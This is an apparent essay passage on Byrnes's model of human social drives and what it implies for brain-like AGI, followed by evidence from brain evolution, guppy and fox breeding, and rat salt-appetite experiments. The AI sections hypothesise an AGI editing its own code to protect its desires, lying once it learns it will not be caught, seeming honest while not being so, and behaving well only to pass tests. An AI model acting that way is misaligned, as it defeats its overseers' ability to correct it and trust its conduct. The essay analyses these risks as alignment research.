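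We mostly don't want to do such things, which Byrnes attributes to Approval Reward. People want admiration from those they admire, so they adopt their norms. A 13-year-old, for example, copies 17-year-olds and ignores 40-year-olds. Because thoughts alone can trigger the circuit, imagining how one looks to an admired person is slightly rewarding, and Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if some people did this 10,000 times a day. Over the years their self-image comes to include traits that their friends and heroes admire, and living up to it feels good even when they are alone, which is how Byrnes explains pride. A woman who takes pride in her honesty is reluctant to tell a particular lie, rather than trying to maximise the amount of honesty in the world, and that reluctance can rule out a plan however good its results would be.

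Other researchers describe pride and norms differently. *Pride* (Tracy, Mercadante and Hohm, 2023) treats pride as the emotional basis for gaining social rank, which is less reassuring to build into a powerful machine. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a theory in which people have a dedicated system for learning norms, following them and punishing those who don't. If that theory is right, engineers who copied only Approval Reward would leave out part of what makes people law-abiding.

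A reader of *Social drives 2* also doubted that approval could have started the habit of punishing offenders, because nobody earns approval for punishing until others see it as a sign of good values. Byrnes replied that people first get angry with whoever makes their own lives worse. Onlookers then learn that anger at a liar is a sign of caring about honesty, so the anger can begin to win approval. His answer depends on the enemy setting, which he would like to leave out of a machine. A machine without it could still learn the pattern by watching people, but would probably have less urge to join in.

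The two drives also have to stay in balance. Byrnes's optimist argues that a machine with extremely strong Sympathy Reward would ruthlessly maximise pleasure and one with extremely weak Sympathy Reward would do nothing, so some strength in between must influence the machine without overriding everything else. The pessimist more or less accepts this but points out that nobody knows the right strength. The right strength may also depend on how capable the agent is. Suppose an agent loses 10 units of pride by breaking a promise and gains the equivalent of 1 unit for each person it makes happy. It would keep the promise if breaking it helped three people but break it to help three million, even though its drives were exactly the same. Human sympathy may not add up like this, since the circuit seems to register one momentary impression at a time, but people who reason explicitly about numbers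 can do the adding themselves, and an enhanced person who did so would face the same problem as a machine.

Clever planning can also get around pride. A reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) compared this to walking to work through a passage that smells terrible, where the smell discourages taking that route but doesn't discourage wearing a mask. Similarly, an agent that dislikes feeling that it is misleading people might find a way to mislead them without triggering that feeling. The optimist replies that pride can also be forward-looking, because people care about the whole story of their lives, including what sort of influence they have on the world, and gradually corrupting everyone's norms makes an unattractive story. The pessimist finds this vague. Byrnes concludes that the problem could well occur in practice, but that the pessimist was wrong to think it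 insoluble in principle.

### Looking away

Sympathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant. Maria can get relief by helping, but she can also get it by arranging not to feel sympathy. *Social drives 1* lists five ways to do this:

- She can think about something else.
- She can attend to the person in a way that doesn't trigger the person signal, for instance by looking at a deformity and not the face.
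- She can come to see the person as an enemy.
- She can come to see the person as unimportant, which lowers her arousal.
- She can persuade herself that the person is really fine.

All five bring relief, so the drive that motivates people to help also rewards them for evading it. Byrnes thinks the real puzzle is why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. His partial answer is that people enjoy seeing themselves as compassionate, that anxiety draws their attention back, and that they have other social drives, including love and a general interest in others.

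Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues provide independent support for the third route in *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization*, reporting that hostile emotions can lead people to see other groups as less than human. But a single switch between friend and enemy may be too simple. A reader of *Social drives 1* objected that people can feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier and still want that soldier's side to lose. Byrnes has answered a similar question, about friends who are also rivals, by suggesting that people switch rapidly between two ways of seeing the same person. People might likewise see the soldier as a friend when they notice the wound and as an enemy when they notice the uniform.

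The set of beings people sympathize with can change even if the detectors stay the same. Some people regard bees as little automatons until they read an essay or their friends start to care about bees. Byrnes also speculates that until sometime between about 1300 and 800 BC, realistic statues seemed alive to adults in the ancient Near East, who fed and dressed them.

An enhanced person would inherit all five ways of looking away, and the fourth could get worse as their abilities grew. Arousal tracks how much is at stake in an encounter. If ordinary people could no longer do much to help or hurt someone, dealing with them might come to feel trivial, and sympathy for them would weaken even though the circuit hadn't changed. Designers of a machine could avoid this by fixing its arousal at a high level when it thinks about people, just as they could fix the other setting at "friend". They could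 also make attention to people rewarding in itself, as Byrnes suggests. The machine could still engage in wishful thinking about whether people are well, and its detectors would have to identify people correctly. Byrnes would tune the detectors to humans and let animals benefit indirectly from humans' concern for them.

### Tampering with the drives

Looking away leaves the drive itself intact, but a capable learner might try to change the drive or stop it from changing the learner's desires. People do this in small ways. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to start wanting cigarettes. An AGI could likewise avoid certain experiences, or it could edit its own code to set the rate at which its desires change to zero, which Byrnes notes would be much easier than brain surgery.

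Almost any agent with plans for the distant future has a reason to protect its present desires. Byrnes imagines a man who is years into a successful campaign for nuclear disarmament when somebody offers him a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. He refuses because he would stop campaigning. Byrnes regards protecting one's desires as a very strong tendency but not an inevitable one, because people often accept that their desires will change over the decades and call it getting wiser. One reader replied that ordinary people aren't trying hard enough to notice that protecting their goals would help them achieve those goals, and that minds far more capable than von Neumann's might notice. The reader was writing about AGI, but the point applies equally to greatly enhanced people.

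An agent that protects its desires will protect kind ones as readily as cruel ones, so a lot depends on what it wants when it first becomes able to protect them. An enhanced adult would at least have grown up with other people before that point. A machine might become able to edit itself much sooner, and Byrnes doubts the good motives would come first. He expects seeming honest to be easier to learn than being honest, because how an agent seems affects people's reactions immediately.

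A reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* considered how a learner might try to disconnect its own sympathy. It could weaken the link between the thought "she feels pain" and the circuits that make the thought unpleasant. While the learner keeps meeting people, the detectors keep correcting the predictors and the link recovers. The reader thought the attempt might succeed if the learner saw no human face for months. Most people can't avoid faces for that long, but a machine that could choose its own inputs might. Byrnes admits in a footnote that self-modification could eventually undo a designer's choices. He believes that a machine built on any of his plans would choose to keep its drives, if the plan worked at all, but says he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

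### Over- and under-sculpting

Every reward changes an agent, even one that never tampers with itself. Byrnes distinguishes two kinds of learning that go on all the time in a brain-like system. One updates beliefs, as when someone learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, which doesn't change what they want. The other updates desires. He compares it to sculpting, because each reward shapes the learner's desires to match the reward function more closely.

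Over-sculpting occurs when a learner's desires come to match its reward function too closely. For example, if the reward function includes good feedback from humans, a capable enough machine may discover that it can get very good feedback by kidnapping their families. Stopping updates to the learner's desires at some point could prevent this, but it would leave the learner with whatever it wanted at the time, which is called under-sculpting.

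A simplified version of the learning rule shows how a desire can reverse while the reward function stays fixed. After each act, the learner revises its rating of that kind of act:

new rating = old rating + learning rate × (reward received − old rating)

Suppose people punished a machine's first lies, so that its learned value for lying is −10. Later it learns to lie without getting caught, and each successful lie brings a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value rises to −8.9 after one such lie, −7.9 after two, and above zero after 23, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

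A drive that works like human sympathy could impose a penalty of 5 whenever the machine thinks about the person it is deceiving. Each lie would then bring 1 − 5 = −4. The rating would still drift upwards from −10, but it would level off at −4 and never become positive. These numbers are only an illustration. Byrnes makes the same point with a story in which a supernatural being offers him a cup of bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that vaporises a planet of happy aliens too far away ever to affect him. Nobody would find out, yet he refuses because the thought of the aliens suffering is unpleasant in itself. Most reward functions that AI researchers have written depend only on outward events, so they impose no such penalty.

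The example's penalty for lying has to persist when the victim is absent. In Byrnes's account it does, because the predictor behind the person signal learns only when the senses detect a real person. At other times it still makes predictions but doesn't learn. If it also learned when no one was present, no face or voice would confirm its predictions, and the penalty would fade until lying became worthwhile again. Similarly, people can fear harmless garden spiders all their lives because the fear keeps confirming itself and nothing in the brain corrects it.

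Byrnes once took this to mean that pausing some updates nearly explained human kindness, but he corrected himself in 2026. Pausing by itself produces traits such as phobias and risk aversion. The important part of the alien story is that the reward responds to the right thing, the belief that the aliens are happy. So a designer can't produce kindness just by stopping training early.

He now calls the underlying problem the visceral reaction updating dilemma. Suppose a system labels things good or bad, honest or dishonest, and its labels become gut reactions in the AGI. If the AGI keeps learning from new labels, new technology or some other change will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer match what anyone intended. If it stops learning from the labels after a while, its understanding of the world will keep changing, and the old reactions will no longer mean what they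 used to.

People can go wrong whether their brains keep learning or stop. If most of the smiling faces someone saw belonged to artificial companions, a brain that kept learning from faces would pick up the wrong lessons about what makes people happy, even if its detectors worked perfectly. But if the brain stopped learning, its lessons would become outdated. A reader of *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* gives the example of a parent whose love began with a baby's face and has to adapt as the child grows up. The reader adds that a learner's own concepts may change even faster than the people around it, and that the predictors of a rapidly improving AGI would have to keep up.

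The human compromise of learning mainly when real people are present may depend on how fast the learner thinks. A machine that thought a hundred times as fast as a person but saw the same number of faces a day would do a hundred times as much thinking between corrections, giving its concepts more opportunity to shift. An enhanced person with an ordinary biological brain would probably lose much less contact with other people per hour of thought. Designers could show the machine many videos, but Byrnes expects videos to support only Sympathy Reward. Approval Reward needs live people who react to the machine, and they can't react a hundred times as fast.

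### Values under new concepts

Even without tampering or over-training, a desire can change when the concepts it involves change. Suppose engineers give a machine a strong desire for human flourishing, and it then considers freeing an unhappy religious fundamentalist from their faith. The plan fits some parts of the concept of flourishing and conflicts with others. According to Byrnes, a human would keep thinking about the case from different angles, feel some reaction to each, and gradually form a view. A machine with only its desire for flourishing would have no such reactions to guide it. It might form a preference almost at random or, if it built new concepts to replace the confused one, feel nothing about them.

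This is a good argument for giving a machine drives and not just goals, since a social-instinct AGI, like enhanced people, would have instincts to consult. But consulting them doesn't guarantee a good answer. Another reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* cited the long acceptance of slavery and argued that much of present-day morality comes from culture and deliberate reasoning. Byrnes replied that people absorb culture because their innate drives make them want to, and that every moral movement draws on some innate force. Compassion underlies concern for distant strangers, but xenophobia has an innate source too. He conceded that the drives may not fully determine where people end up.

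That is a large concession, because it means that fixed drives rule out some values, such as a passion for trees with an even number of leaves, but leave a very wide range open. An agent could reason its way from one end of that range to the other without any drive failing.

The same difficulty is behind the choice between locking in present values and leaving them unlocked, which Byrnes calls the value drift dilemma. For a long time he rejected some plans because they locked values in and others because they left values unlocked, and he began to suspect that alignment had no good solution. He then decided that both of his dilemmas were unavoidable, since humanity would face them even if AGI were impossible. He would leave values unlocked and let gut reactions keep updating, because humanity already lives that way. He hopes that an AGI would use its foresight to preserve the values most important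 to it.

Humans face these dilemmas too, but under easier conditions. Moral change has usually taken generations, different societies have changed in different directions, and people have been able to reverse many of their ancestors' mistakes. One very powerful agent might change as much in a year, with nobody able to correct it. That agent could be a machine or a person, though a person enhanced by only a step or two would change more slowly and have peers to argue with. Byrnes's favourite plan, a machine that only gives advice, would postpone some of the upheaval because the machine wouldn't have access to new technology at first. He admits the plan wouldn't postpone all of it, because an agent can overturn its own worldview just by thinking hard about philosophy.

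### When nobody can catch the agent

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether norm-following would survive extreme power, and his pessimist and optimist also argue about this.

The pessimist argues that if people behave well largely because they want admiration, a superintelligence with the same motive would brainwash humans into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more. Honesty seems no safer. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. He imagines this because it could happen. A vastly more capable agent could make plans in which discovery was so implausible that it would never imagine being caught, so shame wouldn't restrain it. On this view, Approval Reward makes people of similar power cooperate because they can catch and shame one another, but it can't make a superintelligence kind to humans.

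The optimist agrees that approval produces some motives of this kind but says it also produces pride, which doesn't need an audience. People try to live up to Jesus or even to a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character. Byrnes's own honesty also comes mainly from wanting to protect his picture of himself as honest and correct, rather than from concern about other people's reactions. He worries about being caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't mind, yet annoying people in public hardly bothers him if he is sure he is right. The distinction matters for safety because a ruthless machine that only feared getting caught would wait until it had a plan good enough to avoid it.

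The pessimist accepts that pride can work for a while but doubts that it lasts without occasional real approval and shame, because people go wrong when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and in Byrnes's view stayed fairly humble. If humans do need occasional reminders from other people, the optimist adds, engineers might find the setting responsible for that need and change it in a machine. The pessimist thinks the need is more than an adjustable setting. It comes from the visceral reaction updating dilemma, since gut reactions that real events never correct will eventually lose their meaning.

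*Social drives 2* takes a position between the two. Someone who is certain that nobody will ever find out still feels some reluctance to do what a friend would disapprove of, just as a person sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside stays nervous, because a belief doesn't immediately cancel a gut reaction. But Byrnes says this only about the short term. Power can also undermine the correction that approval is supposed to provide. Powerful people can choose their company, and flatterers are pleasant company. Even frank subordinates may start to flatter them, because people want the approval of those who are important. An enhanced person could therefore have plenty of human contact and still stop receiving honest disapproval. A machine's designers could choose whose approval counted, but that would give the machine a motive to impress those people by whatever means worked.

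Byrnes sides partly with the optimist. He thinks some motives can survive extreme differences in power, but that they form only under certain conditions, and he distinguishes two ways people come to take pride in something. Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur because the people he admires are connoisseurs. Or he might love wine, come to admire others who love it, and feel proud that such people would admire him. Byrnes trusts the second route more, because pride that starts with other people's approval can easily turn into a wish merely to look good to them. For a machine, he would replace the love of wine with a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. He hopes these would grow into pride in being honest and sharing what it has worked out, as he believes they did in him.

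Byrnes admits he would never have thought of such a roundabout scheme without the human example, and his pessimist is terrified of relying on it under unprecedented power. The scheme may also depend partly on a mistake. People like to share their interests partly because they seem to assume that others find those interests equally exciting. Byrnes used to explain this as a false belief about other minds, which a very intelligent learner would soon correct. He now leans towards explaining it as interference between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others, which would be more likely to last, but he is still quite unsure. If his earlier explanation was right, greater intelligence would weaken the motive to share the truth, in enhanced people as well as in machines.

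## Evidence from brain evolution and selective breeding

Human evolution may have come close to enlarging the learning subsystem while leaving the steering subsystem alone, which nobody has done experimentally in a person. Over about six million years, our ancestors' cortexes grew several times larger, and people still nurse their young, make friends and feel shame. If the hypothalamus and brainstem barely changed in that time, a nearly fixed set of drives has kept influencing a much larger learner. If they changed along with the cortex, human evolution shows only that natural selection can fit drives to a larger learner given enough time.

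### How much each part grew

In 1981 Heinz Stephan and colleagues published the volumes of primate brain regions, and researchers still use these figures to compare species. In their data, the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex, is about 290 cubic centimetres in a chimpanzee and 1,000 in a human, or 3.5 times as large. The human cerebellum is 3.1 times as large as the chimpanzee's, the midbrain only 2.2 times, and the medulla, at the bottom of the brainstem, 1.7 times. The region that contains the hypothalamus is also 2.2 times as large, but most of it is thalamus, which exchanges signals with the cortex, so the hypothalamus itself may have grown less. These ratios are a rough guide to how the human brain evolved, because chimpanzees are not our ancestors and humans have heavier bodies. They suggest that the steering regions grew, but less than the learner did.

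The amygdala is harder to place because it includes parts of both subsystems. In 2012, Nicole Barger and colleagues counted its neurons in humans and apes and found nearly 60% more in the human lateral nucleus than the trend among other primates predicts. That nucleus receives much of the cortex's processed information about sights and sounds, and Byrnes counts it as part of the learning subsystem. The extra neurons therefore fit the pattern of an expanding learning subsystem, although they are where learned perceptions feed into fear and other reactions.

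Volume is weak evidence about drives, however, because a hypothalamus of the same size could reward different things, and one twice as large could perform the same functions with bigger neurons.

### Two ways for a brain to grow

In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) propose that the two subsystems grow by different rules. They used the mouse atlas that Marblestone cites, which sorts neurons by their active genes, and compared the number of neuron types in each region with a separate estimate of the number of neurons. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but their subregions mostly repeat the same few types.

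The preprint describes both patterns with a power law:

number of cell types = k × (number of neurons)^b

Types increase more slowly than neurons when b is below 1, as Chen and Macosko find in the learning subsystem, and faster when b is above 1, as they find in the steering subsystem. For example, a region with twice as many neurons would have only 15% more types if b were 0.2, but 2.3 times as many if b were 1.2.

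Their explanation is that a general learning algorithm doesn't depend on what it learns. Evolution can therefore add capacity by copying the same circuit, much as engineers enlarge a neural network without rewriting its code. In our ancestors, the cells that produce cortical neurons multiplied more. Innate reactions can't share circuits so easily. The circuit for swallowing, for instance, is no use for thirst, because it has to contract dozens of muscles in the right order while the brainstem keeps track of breathing, so that food doesn't enter the airway.

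This theory is only partly encouraging for both proposals. If a bigger learning system needs no new kinds of parts, evolution could have enlarged the cortex without redesigning anything beneath it, and perhaps biologists could too. But if steering regions grow mainly by adding cell types, and ours are about twice the size of a chimpanzee's, then our ancestors probably acquired some new innate circuits as well. Chen and Macosko note that even the midbrain, which changes slowly, has gained cell types in recent evolutionary time. Innate rewards also vary a lot between species, as with squirrels and their nuts, so the steering subsystem is unlikely to be the part that stayed fixed.

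The data can't settle the matter, because they compare regions within one mouse brain. A large region may differ from a small one in ways unrelated to how a human region differs from a chimpanzee's. Kimberly Siletti and colleagues' 2023 human atlas also found great diversity in the midbrain and hindbrain, but a real test would count neuron types in humans and chimpanzees by the same method. The counts also depend on how finely researchers divide neurons that differ only gradually. As with the earlier mouse work, they don't show what the connections contain.

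The preprint also doesn't give Byrnes's model independent support. Chen worked on the mouse atlas too, and according to the acknowledgments, Byrnes inspired the subsystem concept and helped with the writing. The atlas is still good evidence about cell types, and other groups' atlases show the same pattern. But the idea that compassion is among the drives these cells encode comes from the theory, and no one has found cells that encode it.

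Chen and Macosko also give an example of a drive that persists but no longer serves the animal well. Caribou time their migration by day length, while the growth of the plants they eat depends on temperature. As the climate has warmed, the plants' growing season has shifted, but the caribou still migrate at the same time. A much more intelligent person could change their surroundings far faster than the climate has changed for caribou.

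### Whether a larger cortex would disturb the rest

A larger cortex might change what the steering subsystem does even if the subsystem itself stayed the same. Terrence Deacon, a biological anthropologist, argued in the 1990s that growing brain regions compete for connections. A region that sends out more fibres gains more targets, and fibres from its smaller neighbours die back. A cortex that outgrew the rest of the brain would therefore take over connections in the structures beneath it. Deacon thought this was how humans gained deliberate control of the voice, because in humans fibres from the cortex reach the brainstem cells that work the larynx. If he is right, an enlarged cortex could also gain influence over the circuits for fear or sympathy, even if nobody altered them.

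Deacon's human example is Williams syndrome, caused by a missing stretch of chromosome 7. People with the syndrome are extremely sociable, and as children they lack the usual fear of strangers. They often talk fluently but struggle with arithmetic and shapes. Deacon noted that the back of their cortex is small while the frontal lobes are close to normal size, and suggested that signals from the frontal lobes, including some social emotions, dominate other signals. But the missing stretch contains about two dozen genes, and some of them may affect social drives directly. His broader claim that human evolution enlarged the frontal cortex out of proportion is also in doubt, since Katerina Semendeferi and colleagues reported in 2002 that it takes up about the same share of the cortex in humans as in great apes.

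In 2009, Yudkowsky built on Deacon's work to argue that making people smarter would be much harder than it sounds. Each part of the brain evolved while the other parts worked as they do now, so it may fail when they change. Natural selection has made brains robust only to the conditions they encountered. A brain might tolerate one or even two alterations but have no tolerance left by the sixth. Yudkowsky noted that a fairly subtle chemical imbalance may be enough to cause psychosis, which he took as a sign of how narrow the safe range is. He also warned that enhanced people might not notice their goals gradually shifting as their emotional balance changed.

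In 2009 he thought that people who proposed enhancing humans instead of building AI were overlooking how easily enhancement could drive someone mad, and that a cleanly designed AI could in principle upgrade itself more safely. By 2025 he and Soares were calling humans "pre-aligned" and recommending enhancement by a step or two. The two positions are compatible if the brain can tolerate one or two steps, but the earlier argument provides no way to tell how much it can tolerate.

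The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested looking for hidden dangers in a change by asking why evolution hasn't already made it, if it would be purely beneficial and could easily have arisen by mutation. For larger brains, some of the likely reasons have nothing to do with sanity or values: brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Modern food and surgery have made both problems less serious, but larger brains might also harm the mind. Breeding experiments can test for such harm directly.

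### Guppies with larger brains

Researchers in Sweden bred guppies for large and small brains, starting from descendants of wild fish from Trinidad. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* describes the procedure. In each of three separate populations, the researchers let 75 pairs breed, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They scored each pair by how much heavier or lighter its brains were than expected for its body size. The offspring of the top and bottom quarters became the parents of the next generation. After two generations, the large-brained females had brains 9.0% heavier for their body size than the small-brained females, and the difference in males was 7.7%. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that by the fifth generation the lines differed by 15.4% in brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons.

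To test learning, the team put a card with two symbols at one end of a tank and a card with four at the other, and always left food beside the same number. Large-brained females learned which card to swim to better than small-brained ones. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe suggested that the small-brained fish might not have eaten during training, and so had nothing to learn from, or that the large-brained fish might have been hungrier, already preferred one number, or paid more attention to visual signs. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, answered that the fish had no other food, so all of them must have eaten, and that untrained fish from the same lines showed no clear preference linked to brain size. In a separate feeding test of 24 females, the large-brained ones were no keener to eat. The team's reply about attention is weaker, because it argued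 that the visual regions hadn't grown out of proportion, but fish can differ in what they notice without that.

In later tests, larger brains seem to have helped with some tasks and not others. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) found that large-brained males learned their way through a maze faster when a female was waiting at the end. But brain size made no difference to learning strategies in a test where the correct answer kept switching. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring, the kind of drawback Bostrom's test would suggest.

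Temperament changed too, although nobody had selected for it. Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014), in *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, put 72 fish one at a time into an unfamiliar round arena. The large-brained fish calmed down faster and began exploring sooner, and the females among them spent more time in the exposed centre. After half an hour in a small, brightly lit beaker, large-brained fish had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their bodies, though the two lines had similar levels when undisturbed. The large-brained fish were also less willing to eat an unfamiliar food that sank. The researchers suggest that a fish that understands its surroundings better has less to fear.

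This experiment enlarged more than the learner, so its result doesn't rule out enlarging a learner without changing its temperament. *Evolution of brain region volumes during artificial selection for relative brain size* (Kotrschal, 2017) reports scans of 11 brain regions, which had all grown roughly in proportion. The hypothalamus was one of them, so the calmer fish may have been calmer because their drives were different.

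### Guppies with larger forebrains

A later experiment came closer to what both proposals assume. In *Rapid mosaic brain evolution under artificial selection for relative telencephalon size*, Fong, Rogell and colleagues (2021) bred guppies for a larger or smaller telencephalon relative to the rest of the brain. The telencephalon is the front part of the brain, which fish rely on for much of their learning and decision-making. After four generations, the large and small lines differed in telencephalon size by 10.1% in females and 9.5% in males, with no significant difference in the hypothalamus or any other region measured. There was a hint of a larger hypothalamus in males, and size alone wouldn't reveal a change in wiring, but the selection mostly affected the telencephalon. Unlike the fish with larger brains overall, the fish with a larger telencephalon had as many offspring as the others.

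Triki, Fong and colleagues also linked the larger telencephalon to better executive function, the abilities that keep behaviour directed at a goal. These fish were better at getting round an obstacle to reach a reward, learning that the correct choice had switched, and holding information in memory.

Breeding guppies for a larger or smaller telencephalon hardly changed their social behaviour. Boussard, Ahlkvist and colleagues (2024), in *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy*, filmed 960 fish in shoals of eight. Fish from the two lines swam equally close together and were equally aligned with their neighbours. They also kept the same distance from the exposed centre of the arena, which suggests they were equally bold. Boussard, Ahlkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals*, released shoals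 into a Y-shaped maze with a model of a predatory fish in one arm. On average, most of the shoal reached the safe arm in 50 seconds if the fish had a large telencephalon and in 75 seconds if they had a small one. The two lines chose the safe arm about equally often and left the starting area about equally soon, so the larger telencephalon made fish quicker to escape without making them noticeably bolder.

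I would expect something like this if drives stay stable while the learner grows. It is the most direct evidence of that from breeding so far, but it is very limited.

The 10% difference in telencephalon size between the two lines is tiny compared with the growth of the human cortex, and the fish lived in the same kind of tank throughout, with no new powers to misuse. Goldfish shoal less after losing the whole telencephalon, so this region contributes to social behaviour, and a much larger change in its size might still affect that behaviour.

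### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the opposite kind of experiment in Siberia, selecting animals for temperament and letting any changes in learning follow. Lyudmila Trut ran the work with him and continued it after he died. According to Trut's 1999 account, they started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. An experimenter regularly offered each growing pup food while trying to stroke it, and noted whether it fled, bit, tolerated the contact or sought it out. No more than about 5% of the males and 20% of the females were allowed to breed. The staff didn't train the foxes and kept contact with them brief, so that any tameness would come mainly from their genes.

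By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were in the tamest class, which whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. By the twentieth it was 35%, and by the late 1990s at least 70%. After 12 generations, stress hormones in the blood had fallen to little more than half the usual level. Ordinary pups started to fear new things at about six weeks, but the tame pups started at nine weeks or later, which gave them longer to get used to people. So a small change in the timing of an innate reaction can alter what an animal learns to like. In 2005 Brian Hare and colleagues found that the tame pups were also better than ordinary ones at following a pointing finger to hidden food, although nobody had bred them for that skill.

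The experiment also became famous for the claim that selecting for tameness alone produced floppy ears, curly tails and white patches. Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged this in 2020. They traced the foxes' ancestry to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century, and showed that some of those foxes already had white patches and were friendly to people. Trut and colleagues replied that their foxes were very different from the Canadian ones. The dispute matters less for behaviour, because foxes from similar stock that were not selected for tameness stayed much warier, and another line selected for aggression became more aggressive. But if the founders' ancestors had already gone through decades of informal selection, the change in behaviour took more generations than the official count includes.

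Selecting foxes for temperament apparently changed the learning subsystem as well as the drives, so the fox experiments don't isolate the drives perfectly either. In 2021, Erin Hecht and colleagues scanned the brains of 30 male foxes and found that both the tame and the aggressive lines had more grey matter than ordinary farm foxes, including in parts of the prefrontal cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum.

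### Time to adjust the drives

Fox breeding shows the main problem with treating human evolution as a test of the shared claim. Breeders can change an animal's temperament substantially in ten or twenty generations, and natural selection had about 240,000 generations (six million years at 25 years each) to adjust human drives while the cortex grew. Whenever a slightly larger cortex made some drive work badly, the people whose drives still worked would have left more children, so we see only the combinations of cortex and drives that survived.

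The adjustments could have changed existing drives rather than added new ones. Sympathy that adds up across people can outweigh pride once an agent can help enough of them, as in the earlier example of the broken promise. As our ancestors became able to affect more people, selection could have strengthened pride or limited how far sympathy adds up, and neither change would be visible in a skull. Selection also favoured whatever left more descendants, whether or not it was kind, so it could have adjusted hostility towards outsiders as precisely as care for children.

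The guppies with a larger telencephalon largely avoid this problem, because the researchers selected for size over only a few generations and not for behaviour. However, the change in those fish was very small. The change in human evolution was large, but the drives had plenty of time to adjust. Neither case shows what happens when the learner grows a lot and the drives have no time to adjust, which is the situation that matters most for the shared claim.

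A human enhancement programme would at least start with drives that evolution has already fitted to a human cortex. If it moved slowly, people could see how one generation turned out before going further, but each generation takes more than twenty years. Selection based on genetic scores for intelligence also doesn't select for a good temperament. The developers of a social-instinct AGI could train many versions quickly and keep the best behaved, much as Belyaev kept the tamest foxes. But unlike the foxes, a capable AGI might behave well in order to pass the test.

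## Experiments and clinical cases in which drives are altered

An injection, a prescribed drug or an injury can change a drive within a single lifetime and leave the animal or person about as intelligent as before, whereas selective breeding takes generations and often changes other parts of the brain as well. If values depend on drives, changing a drive in these ways should change values too.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

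In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, followed by a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall came out before sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away whenever the salt lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the far wall. They walked up to the sugar lever and nibbled it.

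One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that induce the bodily signals of severe salt deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. The next day the salt lever came out again, but no salt water followed. Nearly all the rats approached the lever the first time it appeared, and were sniffing and nibbling it within seconds. Most also licked their paws or stuck out their tongues at it, as rats do when something tastes good. Their behaviour towards the other two levers hardly changed. Once their salt levels had recovered, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, although they hadn't tasted the very salty water again in the meantime.

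The rats had learned that the lever meant salt, and they still knew it. What changed was how much they wanted salt, and that was enough to reverse a dislike that every previous experience had supported. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a formula for such reversals. Leaving out rewards further in the future, one version of it is:

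value now = learned value + log κ

Here κ (kappa) stands for the current state of the body and brain, and equals 1 if that state is the same as during learning. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2. When κ is 1, its natural logarithm is zero and the value stays at −2. If salt deficiency raises κ to 100, the logarithm is about 4.6 and the value becomes 2.6, with no new learning.

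The formula describes the reversal, but a full explanation also has to cover why the change affected the salt lever and not the sugar lever. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (revised in 2026), Byrnes proposes that a Thought Assessor predicts salt whenever the salt lever appears, whatever the rat's state. The steering subsystem has an innate rule that salt is good when the body is short of it, so the same prediction produces a reward once the rat is short of salt. Byrnes finds it unsurprising that such a rule evolved, because an animal that had to discover it by trial and error might die first. He admits that the rats could instead have learned the rule, since they may sometimes have been slightly short of salt while eating slightly salty feed, and generalised from that. He thinks this is less likely but worth checking.

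Experience can affect even a drive as old as the appetite for salt. Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues (2014), in *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, found that a single day of drinking salty water changed how much adult rats liked it afterwards.

### How far ahead a drive can reach

An experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine seems to contradict the salt result. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets, then tested them when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty.

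Byrnes suspects that timing explains most of the difference. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt water came as soon as the lever retracted. In the other experiment, the rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He proposes that predictions of specific bodily events, such as tasting salt, fade quickly with delay and distraction, while the general prediction that a plan will turn out well extends much further into the future. The general prediction has to be learned from past rewards, so it can't reflect a bodily state the animal has never experienced.

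The flap provides some evidence for this. Rats that had trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but often didn't open the flap. Dickinson once behaved much the same way on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon, drank too much wine that evening and threw up. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon, and he felt sick only when he got close to the stalls. In 2026 Byrnes added that this example makes human reactions look more short-sighted than they are, because after gagging on the fruit Dickinson would probably have felt his stomach churn just thinking about it.

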